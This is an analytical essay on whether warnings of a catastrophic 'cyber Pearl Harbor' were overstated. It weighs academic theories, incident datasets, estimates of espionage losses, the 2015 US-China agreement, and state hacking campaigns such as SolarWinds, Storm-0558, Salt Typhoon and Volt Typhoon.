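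Clapper's wording allows for a total risk larger than the risk from any one group. If ten hostile groups each had a 1 percent chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack in a given year, an analyst could fairly call the danger from any one of them remote. But if they acted independently, the chance that at least one would succeed that year would be nearly 10 percent. If each had a 0.1 percent chance, the total would be only about 1 percent. Clapper gave no numbers, so his statement is consistent with either case.

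He also did not think the United States was safe. In *SASC Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2015), his spoken statement that February, he said that 2014 had brought the first destructive cyberattacks by states on American soil, by Iran against a casino company and by North Korea against Sony. He could still reject the catastrophic forecast because he treated whether destructive attacks were happening and whether a catastrophic one was likely as separate questions, which the Pearl Harbor analogy makes hard to do.

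### Whether fear of catastrophe distracted anyone

Lawson and Middleton, writing for the defence news site C4ISRNET, argue that the analogy did practical harm because constant worry about doomsday made it harder to see real threats, including Russia's operations during the 2016 election. They quote James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who said the United States had built a "cyber Maginot Line", after the French border forts that the German army went around in 1940.

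To show this, critics would need to identify money, staff or attention that went to protecting infrastructure and would otherwise have gone to protecting the election. Lawson and Middleton mostly cite other experts' opinions. Clapper's testimony also weakens the critics' case, because he was the country's most senior intelligence official and had rejected the doomsday forecast more than a year before the election.

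The argument is also too easy to reverse. In his 2020 article with Valeriano, Lawson wrote that worry about a major hack of that year's election had distracted the government from SolarWinds. Defenders can't watch everything equally, so after any surprise a critic can blame whatever the defenders were watching. Lawson may be right about both cases, but each needs its own evidence.

The case is somewhat better for everyday crime and spying. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) argues that talk of doom draws attention away from espionage and from ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. A government with a small budget does have to choose, but the basic measures that Chatham House wants more organisations to adopt, such as network security and staff training, would also make a catastrophic attack harder. Distraction is a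 more serious worry when money goes to measures that help only in a catastrophe.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, raises a different objection in CyberScoop's *What gets lost in 'cyber Pearl Harbor'-style rhetoric*. He says talk of cyberwar makes ordinary organisations feel helpless, because they conclude that only armies can deal with it. Panetta replies in the same article that vivid language is "a club across the head" for people who won't pay attention, though he concedes the phrase may be less useful than it was. Both men are speaking from experience. The only experiment the article cites found that people lose interest when they meet jargon in science and politics, but it didn't test language about cybersecurity. If anything, it gives Panetta some support, since most Americans understand "Pearl Harbor" at once.

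Vivid language did not produce quick results in Congress. Lawson and Valeriano described a defence bill from December 2020, eight years after Panetta's speech, as the most significant cybersecurity legislation to date.

### When a warning prevents the attack

Officials who warn of a disaster that has not happened can fairly reply that people should act before one does. John Carlin, while acting head of the Justice Department's national security division, urged business leaders not to wait for a "galvanizing tragedy". He pointed to aviation, where experts called for new security measures after the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988. The 9/11 Commission later had to call for many of the same measures, and the government adopted almost all of them only then.

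A warning that works can look false afterwards. If power companies heed it and an enemy gives up, the public sees no attack, just as it would have if no enemy had planned one.

In late 2024, 33 years after Schwartau's testimony, Chatham House observed that none of the predictions of widespread collapse had come true. If the chance of a catastrophic attack had been 20 percent every year, the chance of getting through 33 years without one would be less than one in a thousand. At 10 percent a year it would be about 3 percent, and at 2 percent a year about 50 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against anyone who kept saying that an attack was imminent, but weak evidence against someone who thought it a small but lasting risk, especially as people now depend on computers far more than they did in 1991.

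To tell a successful warning from a false one, investigators have to look for other traces:

| Why no attack came | What investigators should find |
|---|---|
| The warning improved the defences | Defences that changed after the warning, failed attempts against them, and more damage to similar targets that ignored it |
| The enemy could attack but chose not to | Access to important systems that it never used, or records showing that it feared retaliation |
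| The enemy was saving the attack for a war | Access that it maintains for years, and serious attacks once a war begins |
| The warning exaggerated the enemy's ability | Repeated failures against weak defences, or records of programmes that never worked |

People who warn of a cyber Pearl Harbor have seldom been able to claim that good defences prevented one. McConnell said in 2010 that the United States would lose a cyberwar, Panetta said in 2012 that the country faced a pre-9/11 moment, and MITRE was still calling for a new approach to preparedness in 2025. If the defences stayed as poor as these warnings imply, they are unlikely to be the main reason that no catastrophe occurred.

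The war in Ukraine partly tests the idea that Russia was saving its best cyber weapons. Russian attacks have disabled power grids and communications, according to Chatham House, but have not caused the general collapse some people feared. Russia might still be holding something back for a war with NATO, as Clarke and Knake suggested, but it has already had the chance to use it in a major war.

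## How often states attack through computer networks

The absence of a cyber catastrophe so far is a better guide to the future if there is a reason for it. From about 2012, several political scientists proposed reasons, and two of them began counting the attacks that states had carried out. By their count, states spy on and harass one another through computer networks fairly often, damage things much less often, and have never caused mass deaths that way.

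### Why a state might not bother

In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), Thomas Rid followed the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz in arguing that an act of war must be violent, be a means to an end and have a political purpose. No known cyber operation met all three conditions. Rid classed what others called cyberwar as sabotage, espionage or subversion.

This mostly settles what to call things. As Gartzke points out in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), a new weapon could make war obsolete without being war, if it did for states what armies do now. Hackers who forced a government to give up a province by switching off its banks would have done an army's work, even if nobody had died.

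Gartzke therefore asks what an attacker would gain. States use force either to seize something or to hurt an opponent until it gives way. Hackers can't occupy territory, and engineers can usually repair a power grid or an airport's computers fairly quickly. The victim then has little reason to give way, and is angry and alert. Gartzke imagines Japanese planes at Pearl Harbor dropping bombs that disable ships for only a few days or weeks. Japan would have started the same war against a fleet that was about to recover. A short disruption helps mainly when an army is ready to exploit it, so he expects strong states to use cyberattacks against weak ones more than the reverse.

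Cyberattacks are also hard to use as threats. If a foreign government told Washington that it could switch off American mobile phone networks, officials would have no reason to believe it without proof, and the proof would help them find and fix the weakness. Gartzke calls such capabilities "use and lose". By contrast, the United States could reveal that it had stealth aircraft without losing much, because knowing about a stealth bomber doesn't make it show up on radar. Anonymous threats don't work either, since a victim cannot give in to an attacker it can't identify.

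All of this concerns coercion. An attacker who wants revenge, confusion or a copy of somebody's files doesn't need the victim to concede anything.

### Nineteen months for a six-hour power cut

Gartzke assumes that hackers can cause serious disruption but doubts that they would gain much from it. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), argues that even the disruption is hard to achieve. Hackers work through other people's systems, which they have to learn about without being noticed. They want speed, intense effects and control, but more of one usually means less of the others. Hackers who hurry miss things, and a very destructive operation takes longer to prepare and is harder to contain.

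One of his examples is a power cut in western Ukraine in 2015. The attackers belonged to Sandworm, a group that researchers link to Russian military intelligence. In May 2014 they sent employees of Ukrainian energy companies emails with a malicious attachment about the country's railway system. After somebody opened it, the hackers needed five months to reach the systems that control electrical equipment, and another fourteen to learn how to operate them. On 23 December 2015 they disconnected about thirty substations and flooded the companies' phone lines with calls, and later erased data to slow the repairs. About 230,000 people lost power. Staff switched to manual controls and restored it within six hours. Ukraine lost roughly 0.015 percent of a day's electricity.

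Sandworm spent another year preparing an attack on the grid in Kyiv that could, in theory, have damaged machinery. The hackers entered the wrong network addresses, and the power was back in 75 minutes.

Maschmeyer studied five Russian operations against Ukraine and judged that four had negligible strategic value. The exception was NotPetya, a self-spreading program that destroyed data in 2017 and measurably affected Ukraine's economy. The hacking group Sandworm prepared it in only six months. Maschmeyer counts NotPetya as support for his theory because the program ran out of control and caused a lot of unintended damage. That is fair, but losing control is a serious problem only for an attacker who cares about damage beyond the intended target.

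His way of measuring control also makes the theory look somewhat better than it is. One of his indicators is how quickly the victim undid the damage, so an attack with little lasting effect scores low on control, and that low score is then used to help explain why the effect didn't last. His evidence on long preparation times doesn't have this problem and is more convincing.

The 2015 case also complicates Gartzke's argument that exposure spoils a capability, because it does so only if the victim responds. All the affected companies had discovered the intruders months before the power cut, and none of them acted on it.

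In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer had ignored several important factors when he judged cyber operations to be of limited use. In *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, Maschmeyer (2022) replied that states can use them in many settings, but that they become less attractive as the goal becomes more important and urgent. If he is right, states should rely on them least in the crises that most worry people.

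### Counting attacks between rivals

For years the most visible figures on cyberattacks were nearly worthless. In August 2017 the US Defense Intelligence Agency shared a live map, made by the security company Norse, that appeared to show attacks around the world. *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (Valeriano and Maness, 2018) explains that the map showed attacks on decoy computers, probably by automated programs.

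Valeriano and Maness had been building an alternative since 2010. Their first full study, *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), covered 126 pairs of states with a history of hostility, such as India and Pakistan. They found 110 cyber incidents within 45 larger disputes. Only 20 of the 126 pairs had any incidents.

The researchers count only incidents that meet rules they set out in 2018. The two states must be rivals, and a government must have carried out or approved the attack. The target must be a government body or a private organisation of national importance, such as a power company, a defence contractor or a major newspaper. At least two verifiable sources must attribute the attack to a state, and the researchers wait at least a year before coding an incident so that the facts can become clearer. These rules exclude nearly all the probes of Defense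 Department networks that American officials used to cite, because nobody could trace each probe to a government.

Version 2.0 of the dataset, which Maness, Valeriano and three colleagues described for the Modern War Institute at West Point, contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. Of these, 61 percent are espionage and 28 percent are simple disruption, such as knocking a website offline. Only 10.7 percent are what the researchers call degradation, meaning attempts to damage the target's systems or abilities. The researchers also rate severity from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for an attack that directly causes mass deaths. They rated 115 incidents at level 4, a few at 5 or 6, and none higher.

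The attacks rarely forced concessions. In version 2.0 the victim made a concession in 2.8 percent of incidents, compared with 4.5 percent of the 266 incidents in the previous version. Both figures work out to about twelve concessions, so the 167 added incidents apparently included almost no new successes. This is good evidence for Gartzke, although most of the incidents are espionage, and spies don't ask for concessions. If all twelve concessions came from the other 170 or so incidents, the success rate among those would still be only about 7 percent.

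### Rare compared with what

In 2012 the two researchers wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that a state was 600 times more likely to be the target of a terrorist attack than of a cyberattack (quoted on the Shostack + Friends Blog, 2012). The comparison is lopsided because small private groups carry out much of the world's terrorism, whereas the cyber count included only attacks by states on rival states. The ratio would have been far smaller if the researchers had counted terrorism the same way.

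The average also depends on which pairs are counted. Over eleven years, 110 incidents come to about one every thirteen years for each of the 126 pairs, but one every two years for each of the 20 pairs that used cyberattacks. The most active pair is China and the United States, mostly because of espionage. An American official who relied on the average for all 126 pairs would be falsely reassured, because it includes countries that have no quarrel with the United States.

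Datasets with broader inclusion rules list many more incidents. The *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2* (2024), from EuRepoC, a European research project that tracks politically important cyber incidents, lists 2,889 between January 2000 and early May 2024. Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn describe the newest large collection, which is broader still, in *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* (2026). It includes any event since 2014 that had an identifiable victim and a real effect, whoever caused it, and it contained 16,382 events by early 2026. Criminals were responsible for 74.5 percent and politically motivated activists for 13.2 percent. That leaves at most about 2,000 events that governments could have caused, and some of those must be the work of unidentified attackers.

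A 2016 piece in H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly network on diplomatic history, objected that counting pairs of rival states misses much of what shapes cyber conflict, because private groups matter so much. The Maryland figures support this, though most of what they add is crime, a different danger from the one Panetta described.

### What the counts leave out

All these collections rely on public reports, so their counts change when the reporting does. Valeriano and Maness counted 95 attacks for 2001 to 2011 in their 2012 article and 110 incidents for the same years in 2014. In 2025 Harry and colleagues at Maryland began scanning news in more than 65 languages, and the American share of recorded events fell from 48.8 to 36.9 percent. They think the share probably fell because their coverage improved, not because the attacks shifted. When their news feed failed for two and a half weeks that summer,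 they lost an estimated 40 to 60 records, according to GoTech's *Cyber Events Database* page. Security companies supply many of the reports and choose which attackers to write about.

Valeriano and Maness reply persuasively that no data on conflict are complete, and that a broad sample is better than guessing from a few famous cases such as Stuxnet. Their answer to the common objection that known attacks are only the tip of an iceberg is less convincing. They say the iceberg eventually flips over and gives researchers a representative sample. But they also call what remains hidden "unknowable", and if it is, nobody can check whether the sample is representative. The most careful intruders are presumably the least likely to appear in it.

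Destructive attacks are harder to hide than espionage. A government can't hide a week-long national blackout, although an attacker might pass one off as an accident. A spy who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed. The finding that destructive attacks have been few and fairly mild is therefore much more reliable than any count of espionage.

It is less clear why there have been so few attacks. Valeriano and Maness credit restraint, saying that states fear retaliation, harm to civilians, and enemies who copy the weapon and use it against them. The low numbers would also fit Gartzke's theory that attackers have little to gain and Maschmeyer's that attacks are difficult, but each explanation implies a different future. Restraint could end with a new leader or a war. Attackers would have something to gain if they planned to invade. Difficulty would matter less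 if hackers could learn to run a power company's controls in fourteen days instead of fourteen months. The counts can't show which explanation is right, and they cover no war between major powers.

The researchers also take a position in the policy debate. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), Valeriano and Jensen argue for American restraint in cyber operations, and low numbers support that case. On the other side, people working for the US government contributed to version 2.0, and its authors say they cannot remove the resulting bias.

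### Ukraine before and after 2022

Kostyuk and Zhukov, whose work Valeriano and Maness summarise, examined 1,841 cyber events in Ukraine from 2013 to 2016 and found no discernible effect on the fighting. Conventional attacks led to conventional reprisals, but cyberattacks showed no pattern of escalation. Maschmeyer found no sign that hacking helped Russia take Crimea or part of the Donbas region, even though Russian military doctrine gave hacking a role.

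After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Maryland team recorded a notable spike in disruptive attacks by states and by activists on both sides. Ukraine relied heavily on volunteers such as the IT Army of Ukraine in the early days of the war. The number of attacks can evidently rise fast, so a peacetime rate is a poor guide to wartime. However, the attacks were less severe than some people feared and did not cause a general collapse.

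### Small operations that add up

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett think sceptics are looking for the wrong thing, because states use cyber operations to make continual small gains that accumulate, each too minor to provoke a war. Harknett and Max Smeets wrote in 2020 that such campaigns "can be pivotal in world affairs" without any military violence. American strategy has moved in this direction. *Why Cyber War Is Subversive, and How that Limits its Strategic Value* (Maschmeyer, 2021) describes a shift from deterring attacks to "persistent engagement", which means constantly contesting an adversary's operations.

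The counts are badly suited to testing this idea. Suppose a state carries out 200 operations and gains $50 million from each, or $10 billion in total. A researcher who records severity and concessions will find 200 minor incidents and no successes. Testing the idea properly would require estimating what the state gained from each operation, then subtracting what it spent and what it lost when victims improved their defences. Without such estimates, supporters can too easily defend the theory by describing any harmless intrusion as one step in a campaign that will bring gains later.

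Maschmeyer replies that there is little evidence for these strategic gains, and four of his five Ukrainian cases support him. But all five were attempts to disrupt something, and he deliberately leaves out operations that only collect information. Someone who thinks the gains come mainly from stolen designs and secrets could accept everything he says about Ukraine.

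## Why doubts about cyberwar do not extend to spying

Most reasons for doubting that states will attack through computer networks concern coercion and damage. Spies seek neither, so each reason needs checking again before anyone uses it to dismiss a warning about theft.

### The sceptics' premises applied to theft

Gartzke argued that cyberattacks make poor threats, because an attacker who proves what it can do helps the victim fix the weakness. A spy doesn't need to prove its abilities and works best undetected. If the victim discovers the spy, the spy loses access but keeps the files it has already copied.

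Sceptics also point out that the damage from cyberattacks is usually temporary, but a victim of spying cannot take back a copied file. Some secrets do lose their value. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a Washington think tank's history of Chinese economic espionage, describes a campaign that began in 2008, in which hackers targeted oil companies' bids and possible future sites. A bid is worth little once somebody has won the contract, but a jet engine design can stay useful for decades.

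Fear of retaliation may deter a state from causing a blackout, but it deters spying much less, because most governments spy and expect others to. The security company FireEye (2015) told a congressional commission that intruders face "very little risk and relatively few costs". Governments do sometimes punish spying, especially when the spy passes secrets to a company. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing from firms including Westinghouse and Alcoa. Such charges are still mild compared with the response that a deadly attack on the power grid might provoke.

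Maschmeyer's argument that sabotage is slow and difficult applies only partly to theft. The hackers behind Ukraine's 2015 power cut spent fourteen months learning to operate the controls. A thief could skip that step, but would still have to find the right files and get them out unnoticed.

The rarity of destructive attacks is therefore almost no guide to how often states steal. The sceptics' own figures show that they steal fairly often. In Valeriano and Maness's dataset, cases of espionage outnumber attempts to do damage by nearly six to one, and the true ratio is probably higher because thefts are easier to miss.

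Gartzke's question about what the attacker would gain does still apply, and estimates of the cost of espionage often ignore it.

### "The greatest transfer of wealth in history"

In July 2012 General Keith Alexander, who ran both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, said that cyberattacks were causing "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". He said that intellectual property theft cost American companies $250 billion a year and that cybercrime cost $1 trillion worldwide. He credited the figures to Symantec and McAfee, which sell security software. Maass and Rajagopalan (2012), reporting for the news organisation ProPublica, tried to trace both figures to their sources.

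The $250 billion figure had no identifiable origin. Symantec had taken it from elsewhere, and its footnote cited a legal paper that did not contain the number. One of the researchers said the footnote should have cited a different paper, which cited a 2003 speech by the director of the FBI. The FBI said it had not produced the figure and referred the reporters to a Justice Department document, which credited the US Trade Representative. That office said the figure came from industry and pointed to a paper by the US Chamber of Commerce, which credited the FBI.

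The $1 trillion figure came from a survey of about 1,000 executives that McAfee had commissioned. Their companies lost an average of $4.6 million worth of intellectual property in 2008, and McAfee's staff multiplied that average by the number of similar companies in the countries studied. To reach $1 trillion, about 217,000 companies would each have to lose $4.6 million. The figure appeared in a news release but not in the report it announced, and one of the Purdue University researchers who had analysed the survey told McAfee beforehand that she was concerned about it. President Obama used the figure in a speech in May 2009.

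When a thief copies a design, the owner still has it, and the harm depends on what the thief does with the copy. The word "transfer" suggests that the thief gains what the victim loses, so it fits stolen money better than copied designs. ITIF describes the case of Xiaorong You, an engineer at Coca-Cola who took secrets about a coating for food packaging. Several companies had spent about $120 million developing such coatings. She and her partners planned to compete with them, but the American government broke up the scheme, and a jury convicted her in 2021. The loss would be about $120 million if measured by development costs, but might be almost nothing if measured by lost sales. If the scheme had succeeded, the lost sales could have exceeded $120 million.

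Other estimates are just as hard to reconcile. The Cipher Brief cites a 2013 commission that put American losses from economic espionage at over $300 billion a year, while admitting that it could not find exact figures. A study reported in emptywheel's blog post *Study Shows Cybertheft Really Isn't the Greatest Transfer of Wealth* put the cost of cybertheft at $25 billion to $100 billion, excluding thefts from weapons programmes. Officials could therefore cite anything from $25 billion to $1 trillion, partly because the estimates measured different things.

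### How one false answer becomes $10 billion

Many estimates of cybercrime losses come from surveys that ask a sample of people how much they lost and scale up the answers. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) shows how inaccurate these estimates can be.

Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 people in a population of 200 million, so each respondent represents 200,000 people. If 20 respondents truthfully report losing $500 each, their losses total $10,000 and the estimate for the population is $2 billion. If one other respondent invents a loss of $50,000, that answer adds $50,000 × 200,000, or $10 billion, and the estimate rises to $12 billion.

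Errors in the other direction can't cancel this out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. Even if all 20 real victims forgot their losses, the estimate would fall by only $2 billion.

A 2006 survey of identity theft by the US Federal Trade Commission nearly had a similar problem. The researchers threw out two of nearly 5,000 responses because the answers did not seem to describe identity theft or did not fit the record. Including those two would have added $37.3 billion to an estimate of $15.6 billion.

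A reader can check for this problem by comparing the average loss with the median, which is the middle loss when all the victims' losses are ranked by size. In a 2007 survey of phishing, which uses fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money, the median loss was $200 and the average was $857, so a few large claims must have made up much of the total. Florêncio and Herley recommend discarding any estimate that gives no median or other measure of how concentrated the losses are.

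Their criticism applies to trade secrets too, but victims are less likely to know about the theft. Someone whose bank account is empty usually notices, whereas a company may report no loss because it doesn't know that a spy has copied its designs. A survey can also miss the biggest victims. Florêncio and Herley calculate that a survey of 1,000 American households has only a one in ten chance of including anyone from the richest 0.01 percent, who own about 11 percent of the wealth. A survey of 1,000 companies could just as easily miss the few that lost the most. The true cost of espionage could therefore be well above or well below the published figures.

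### Lindsay's case and Brenner's reply

The political scientist Jon Lindsay made the broadest argument that Americans had overestimated the danger from Chinese hackers. In *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* (2015), he argued that Western countries had better cyber capabilities than China, and that China gained too much from an open internet to seriously try to undermine it. In his Belfer Center summary of the article, *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat*, he found the political, military and espionage threats all overstated.

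On the political side, he wrote that China harasses dissidents and foreign websites, but that its preoccupation with controlling information leaves its own networks open to criminals and foreign spies. He saw little evidence of military skill. Disruptive attacks need careful testing and good intelligence, and China's armed forces were rigidly hierarchical and had never used complex information systems in a war.

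His argument about espionage is different, because he accepts that there is "strong evidence" of aggressive Chinese spying on Western targets. He doubts the payoff, since China struggles to profit even from foreign data it obtains legally. In the formula for expected loss, he leaves the probabilities of attempt and success high and lowers the probability that the thief can use what was taken.

Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence, objected in the same journal that Lindsay focused almost exclusively on operations by one military against another (*Response to Jon Lindsay*, 2015). This objection is only partly fair, at least to the summary, which discusses industrial espionage at some length and says that companies are less well equipped than governments to defend themselves.

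The objection does point to a weakness, however. Lindsay weighs each Chinese threat against American strengths, including America's own spying on China. Those strengths may reassure a general, but they do little for a company whose designs have been stolen, especially since the American government says it does not spy for commercial gain. Pu (2015) adds in *Article Review 38*, a mostly sympathetic review, that China could cause serious problems without catching up with the United States.

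### The 2015 agreement

On 25 September 2015, after months of talk about American sanctions, Presidents Obama and Xi Jinping announced an agreement that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property through computer networks "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

Lin (2018) explains in *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* that the quoted words leave both governments free to steal intellectual property for other purposes, which both wanted to go on doing. A Chinese spy who copied the plans of a fighter aircraft for China's air force would not break the agreement. The White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), shows that Obama included the limit to "commercial advantage" when he described the pledge. Xi, speaking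 through an interpreter, left it out, so anyone who heard only him might have expected much more from the pledge.

The distinction is also hard to apply. Stolen navigation software, for example, could help an airline or a missile designer, and investigators seldom see how the thief uses it.

### Why the intrusions fell

The best-known evidence that Chinese hacking declined comes from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). The company counted 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them in the United States, between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The number of break-ins began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement.

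McClatchy (2018) reported that FireEye counted 72 simultaneous hacking attempts at the peak in 2013, fewer than 30 in the months before the agreement, and as few as six afterwards. By these figures, nearly two-thirds of the fall came before the two presidents announced the agreement. The negotiations could still explain some of that earlier fall, since FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought China might have wanted to avoid bad publicity.

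FireEye attributes the decline to American pressure, public exposure of the hackers and Xi's reforms. The timing best fits American pressure, because prosecutors charged the five army officers in May 2014. Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which began earlier, may also have stopped officers from using state resources for private purposes. But his main reorganisation of military hacking came at the end of 2015, too late to have started the decline. FireEye had some interest in concluding that public exposure works, because it had itself published the most famous report on a Chinese army hacking unit.

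Some former officials and security experts doubt that purely commercial theft was ever a priority for China's leaders, according to MIT Technology Review. If they are right, Xi gave up very little by promising to stop it.

The hackers may also have become harder to detect. The Council on Foreign Relations says industrial espionage moved from China's army to its civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, which chose targets more selectively and used more sophisticated methods. According to The Cipher Brief, the FBI reported a 53 percent rise in economic espionage through computer networks between 2014 and 2015, while FireEye's count was falling. Both figures could be accurate if more victims went to the FBI or if FireEye's customers were not typical.

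Later prosecutions give some support to the idea of better concealment. In 2021 the United States charged people linked to the ministry over a hacking campaign that allegedly ran from 2011 to 2018, a period that includes the supposed lull. But the decline was probably at least partly real. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018), which drew on American intelligence agencies as well as private companies, also found that Chinese activity continued "at lower volumes" than before September 2015. The center's job is to warn about foreign spies, so it had little reason to report a decline unless it believed there had been one.

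### The record since the agreement

By 2018 American officials were accusing China of ignoring the agreement. Segal and Laskai wrote that Chinese theft of intellectual property had again become a point of contention after a "three-year hiatus". The Strategist reports that a US trade investigation concluded in March 2018 that China had continued its policy, more than a decade old, of breaking into American companies for commercial secrets. But CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, found "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement's terms.

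These statements can all be true because the agreement's terms were so narrow. Most of the operations against private companies that American counterintelligence described in 2018 targeted defence contractors or technology firms that serve both governments and businesses. Lin criticised a news story for presenting such activity as a growing threat despite the agreement, because the agreement did not rule out all of it and American agencies did similar things.

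The agreement also covered only theft through computer networks, so even a complete end to hacking would not have stopped theft by other means. A count of network intrusions would never include You's photographs of her computer screen, which she took to get round her employer's security measures. Another engineer, Yu Long, tried to fly to China in November 2014 with documents about the engines of two American fighter aircraft.

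Hacking also continued. In July 2025, Italy arrested Xu Zewei at the United States' request. According to ITIF, he had worked for a Shanghai technology company while taking hacking instructions from China's Ministry of State Security.

Prosecutions are a slow way to learn about espionage. The charges announced in 2021 came three years after the alleged campaign ended and ten years after it began. With a similar delay, a campaign that ran from 2023 to 2026 would become public in 2029. The small number of known cases from the past few years is therefore weak evidence that China is stealing less.

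## State hacking campaigns that sceptics underestimated

Prosecutors may take ten years to publicly describe a hacking campaign, but security companies and governments sometimes do so within months of discovering it. Four campaigns they disclosed between 2020 and 2024 are hard to reconcile with a calm view of state hacking. The American government attributes one to Russia and three to China.

### SolarWinds

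In December 2020 the security company FireEye found that hackers had stolen its tools. Its investigators traced the break-in to Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. The hackers had entered SolarWinds, the Texas company that makes Orion, by September 2019 at the latest, and had hidden a back door in Orion's updates. Customers began installing the compromised updates in March 2020. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature, so customers had no reason to suspect them. The United States later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

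Up to 18,000 organisations installed the back door. In February 2021 the White House said the hackers had gone on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly one in 165 of those exposed. Not using the other back doors probably helped the hackers stay hidden for nine months.

The Russian hackers reached thousands of networks and kept control by taking their time. A reader of Maschmeyer's work on sabotage might have expected them to lose control, as Sandworm did with NotPetya. The case doesn't refute Maschmeyer, who expects slow operations to achieve more and does not apply his theory to pure spying. But his Ukrainian cases don't show that a state is unable to break quietly into a great many organisations at once.

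### The theft of officials' email from Microsoft

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest public account of any of these campaigns. It describes the theft of American officials' email in May and June 2023. The board was a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major incidents for the US government.

When somebody logs in to an email service, the service issues a token, a piece of data that proves who they are, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the forged tokens open business and government accounts too. The hackers could read almost any account on Exchange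 Online, Microsoft's email service.

The hackers targeted 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. Their victims included the commerce secretary, the American ambassador to China and staff preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, because it had paid for a premium licence that recorded which emails people opened and had written its own alert based on those records. The alert had produced false alarms before, but staff investigated anyway.

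The board called the intrusion preventable. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed, and later that year it stopped replacing such keys after a replacement contributed to an outage. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, then realised that it had no evidence for it, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

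The case casts doubt on Valeriano and Maness's suggestion that hidden operations eventually surface and give researchers a representative sample. This operation surfaced because one victim had bought the right licence and set up a way to detect intruders. The case also shows a limit to Lindsay's argument that China struggles to profit from what it steals. That argument works best for industrial data, whereas a Chinese official preparing for talks with Washington can use an ambassador's emails at once, without having to build anything.

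### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is the security industry's name for hackers who broke into telephone and internet companies. Agencies from 13 countries described the hackers' methods in the NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025). The hackers have been active since at least 2021. They take over routers, the machines that direct traffic between networks, and change the settings so they can return and copy what passes through. They also move from one company to another through trusted connections between them.

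The hackers had "considerable success" with flaws that were already public, and the agencies had seen no use of "zero-days", flaws that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about. The advisory links the hackers to at least three Chinese companies that serve China's army and its Ministry of State Security. The stolen data could let Chinese intelligence follow its targets' communications and movements around the world.

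Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026) reports that the Salt Typhoon hackers entered at least nine large American telecoms providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phones of politicians including Donald Trump. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that they compromised hundreds of companies. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many people were exposed, but in principle it could be every customer of those networks.

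The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in January 2025 that its staff had earlier detected the same hackers on government networks. T-Mobile found intruders on its network in 2024, after its security team had spent months looking for suspicious activity. The company's security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre near Seattle and cut the affected machine's cable, and the company largely avoided a wider breach.

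Gallagher also describes a warning that officials kept quiet. In June 2022 a report that CISA had commissioned found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks. CISA withheld it for four years, despite pressure from Congress. Senator Ron Wyden says that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to require better security and prevent the hacks. This is probably too strong, because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not break in through SS7, an old signalling system whose weaknesses the report described. One of them did say the hackers had used it for some early reconnaissance. Even so, the episode supports Benjamin Friedman's point that agencies may stay silent about a danger that would force them to change.

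Salt Typhoon shows a weakness in judging state hacking by severity. Years of access to several national telephone networks would probably rank low on Valeriano and Maness's scale, where the highest score means mass deaths, because nothing broke. The scale measures damage accurately, but it is a poor measure of how much a government has learned.

Other Chinese operations have lasted even longer. In August 2026 American officials seized a set of hacking tools that a group with Chinese government funding had used undetected for more than eight years (Kapko 2026, *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*). A congressional inquiry that month found that three Chinese state-owned telecoms firms still had equipment and network connections in the United States, and that one of their networks lay on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta 2026, *Chinese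 telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). This is weaker evidence of continuing access, because traffic can cross a company's network without the company helping the sender.

### Volt Typhoon

The Volt Typhoon hackers broke into American water, power, transport and communications companies, and in many cases did very little once inside. Microsoft and five allied governments disclosed the campaign in May 2023. Microsoft concluded with only medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026).

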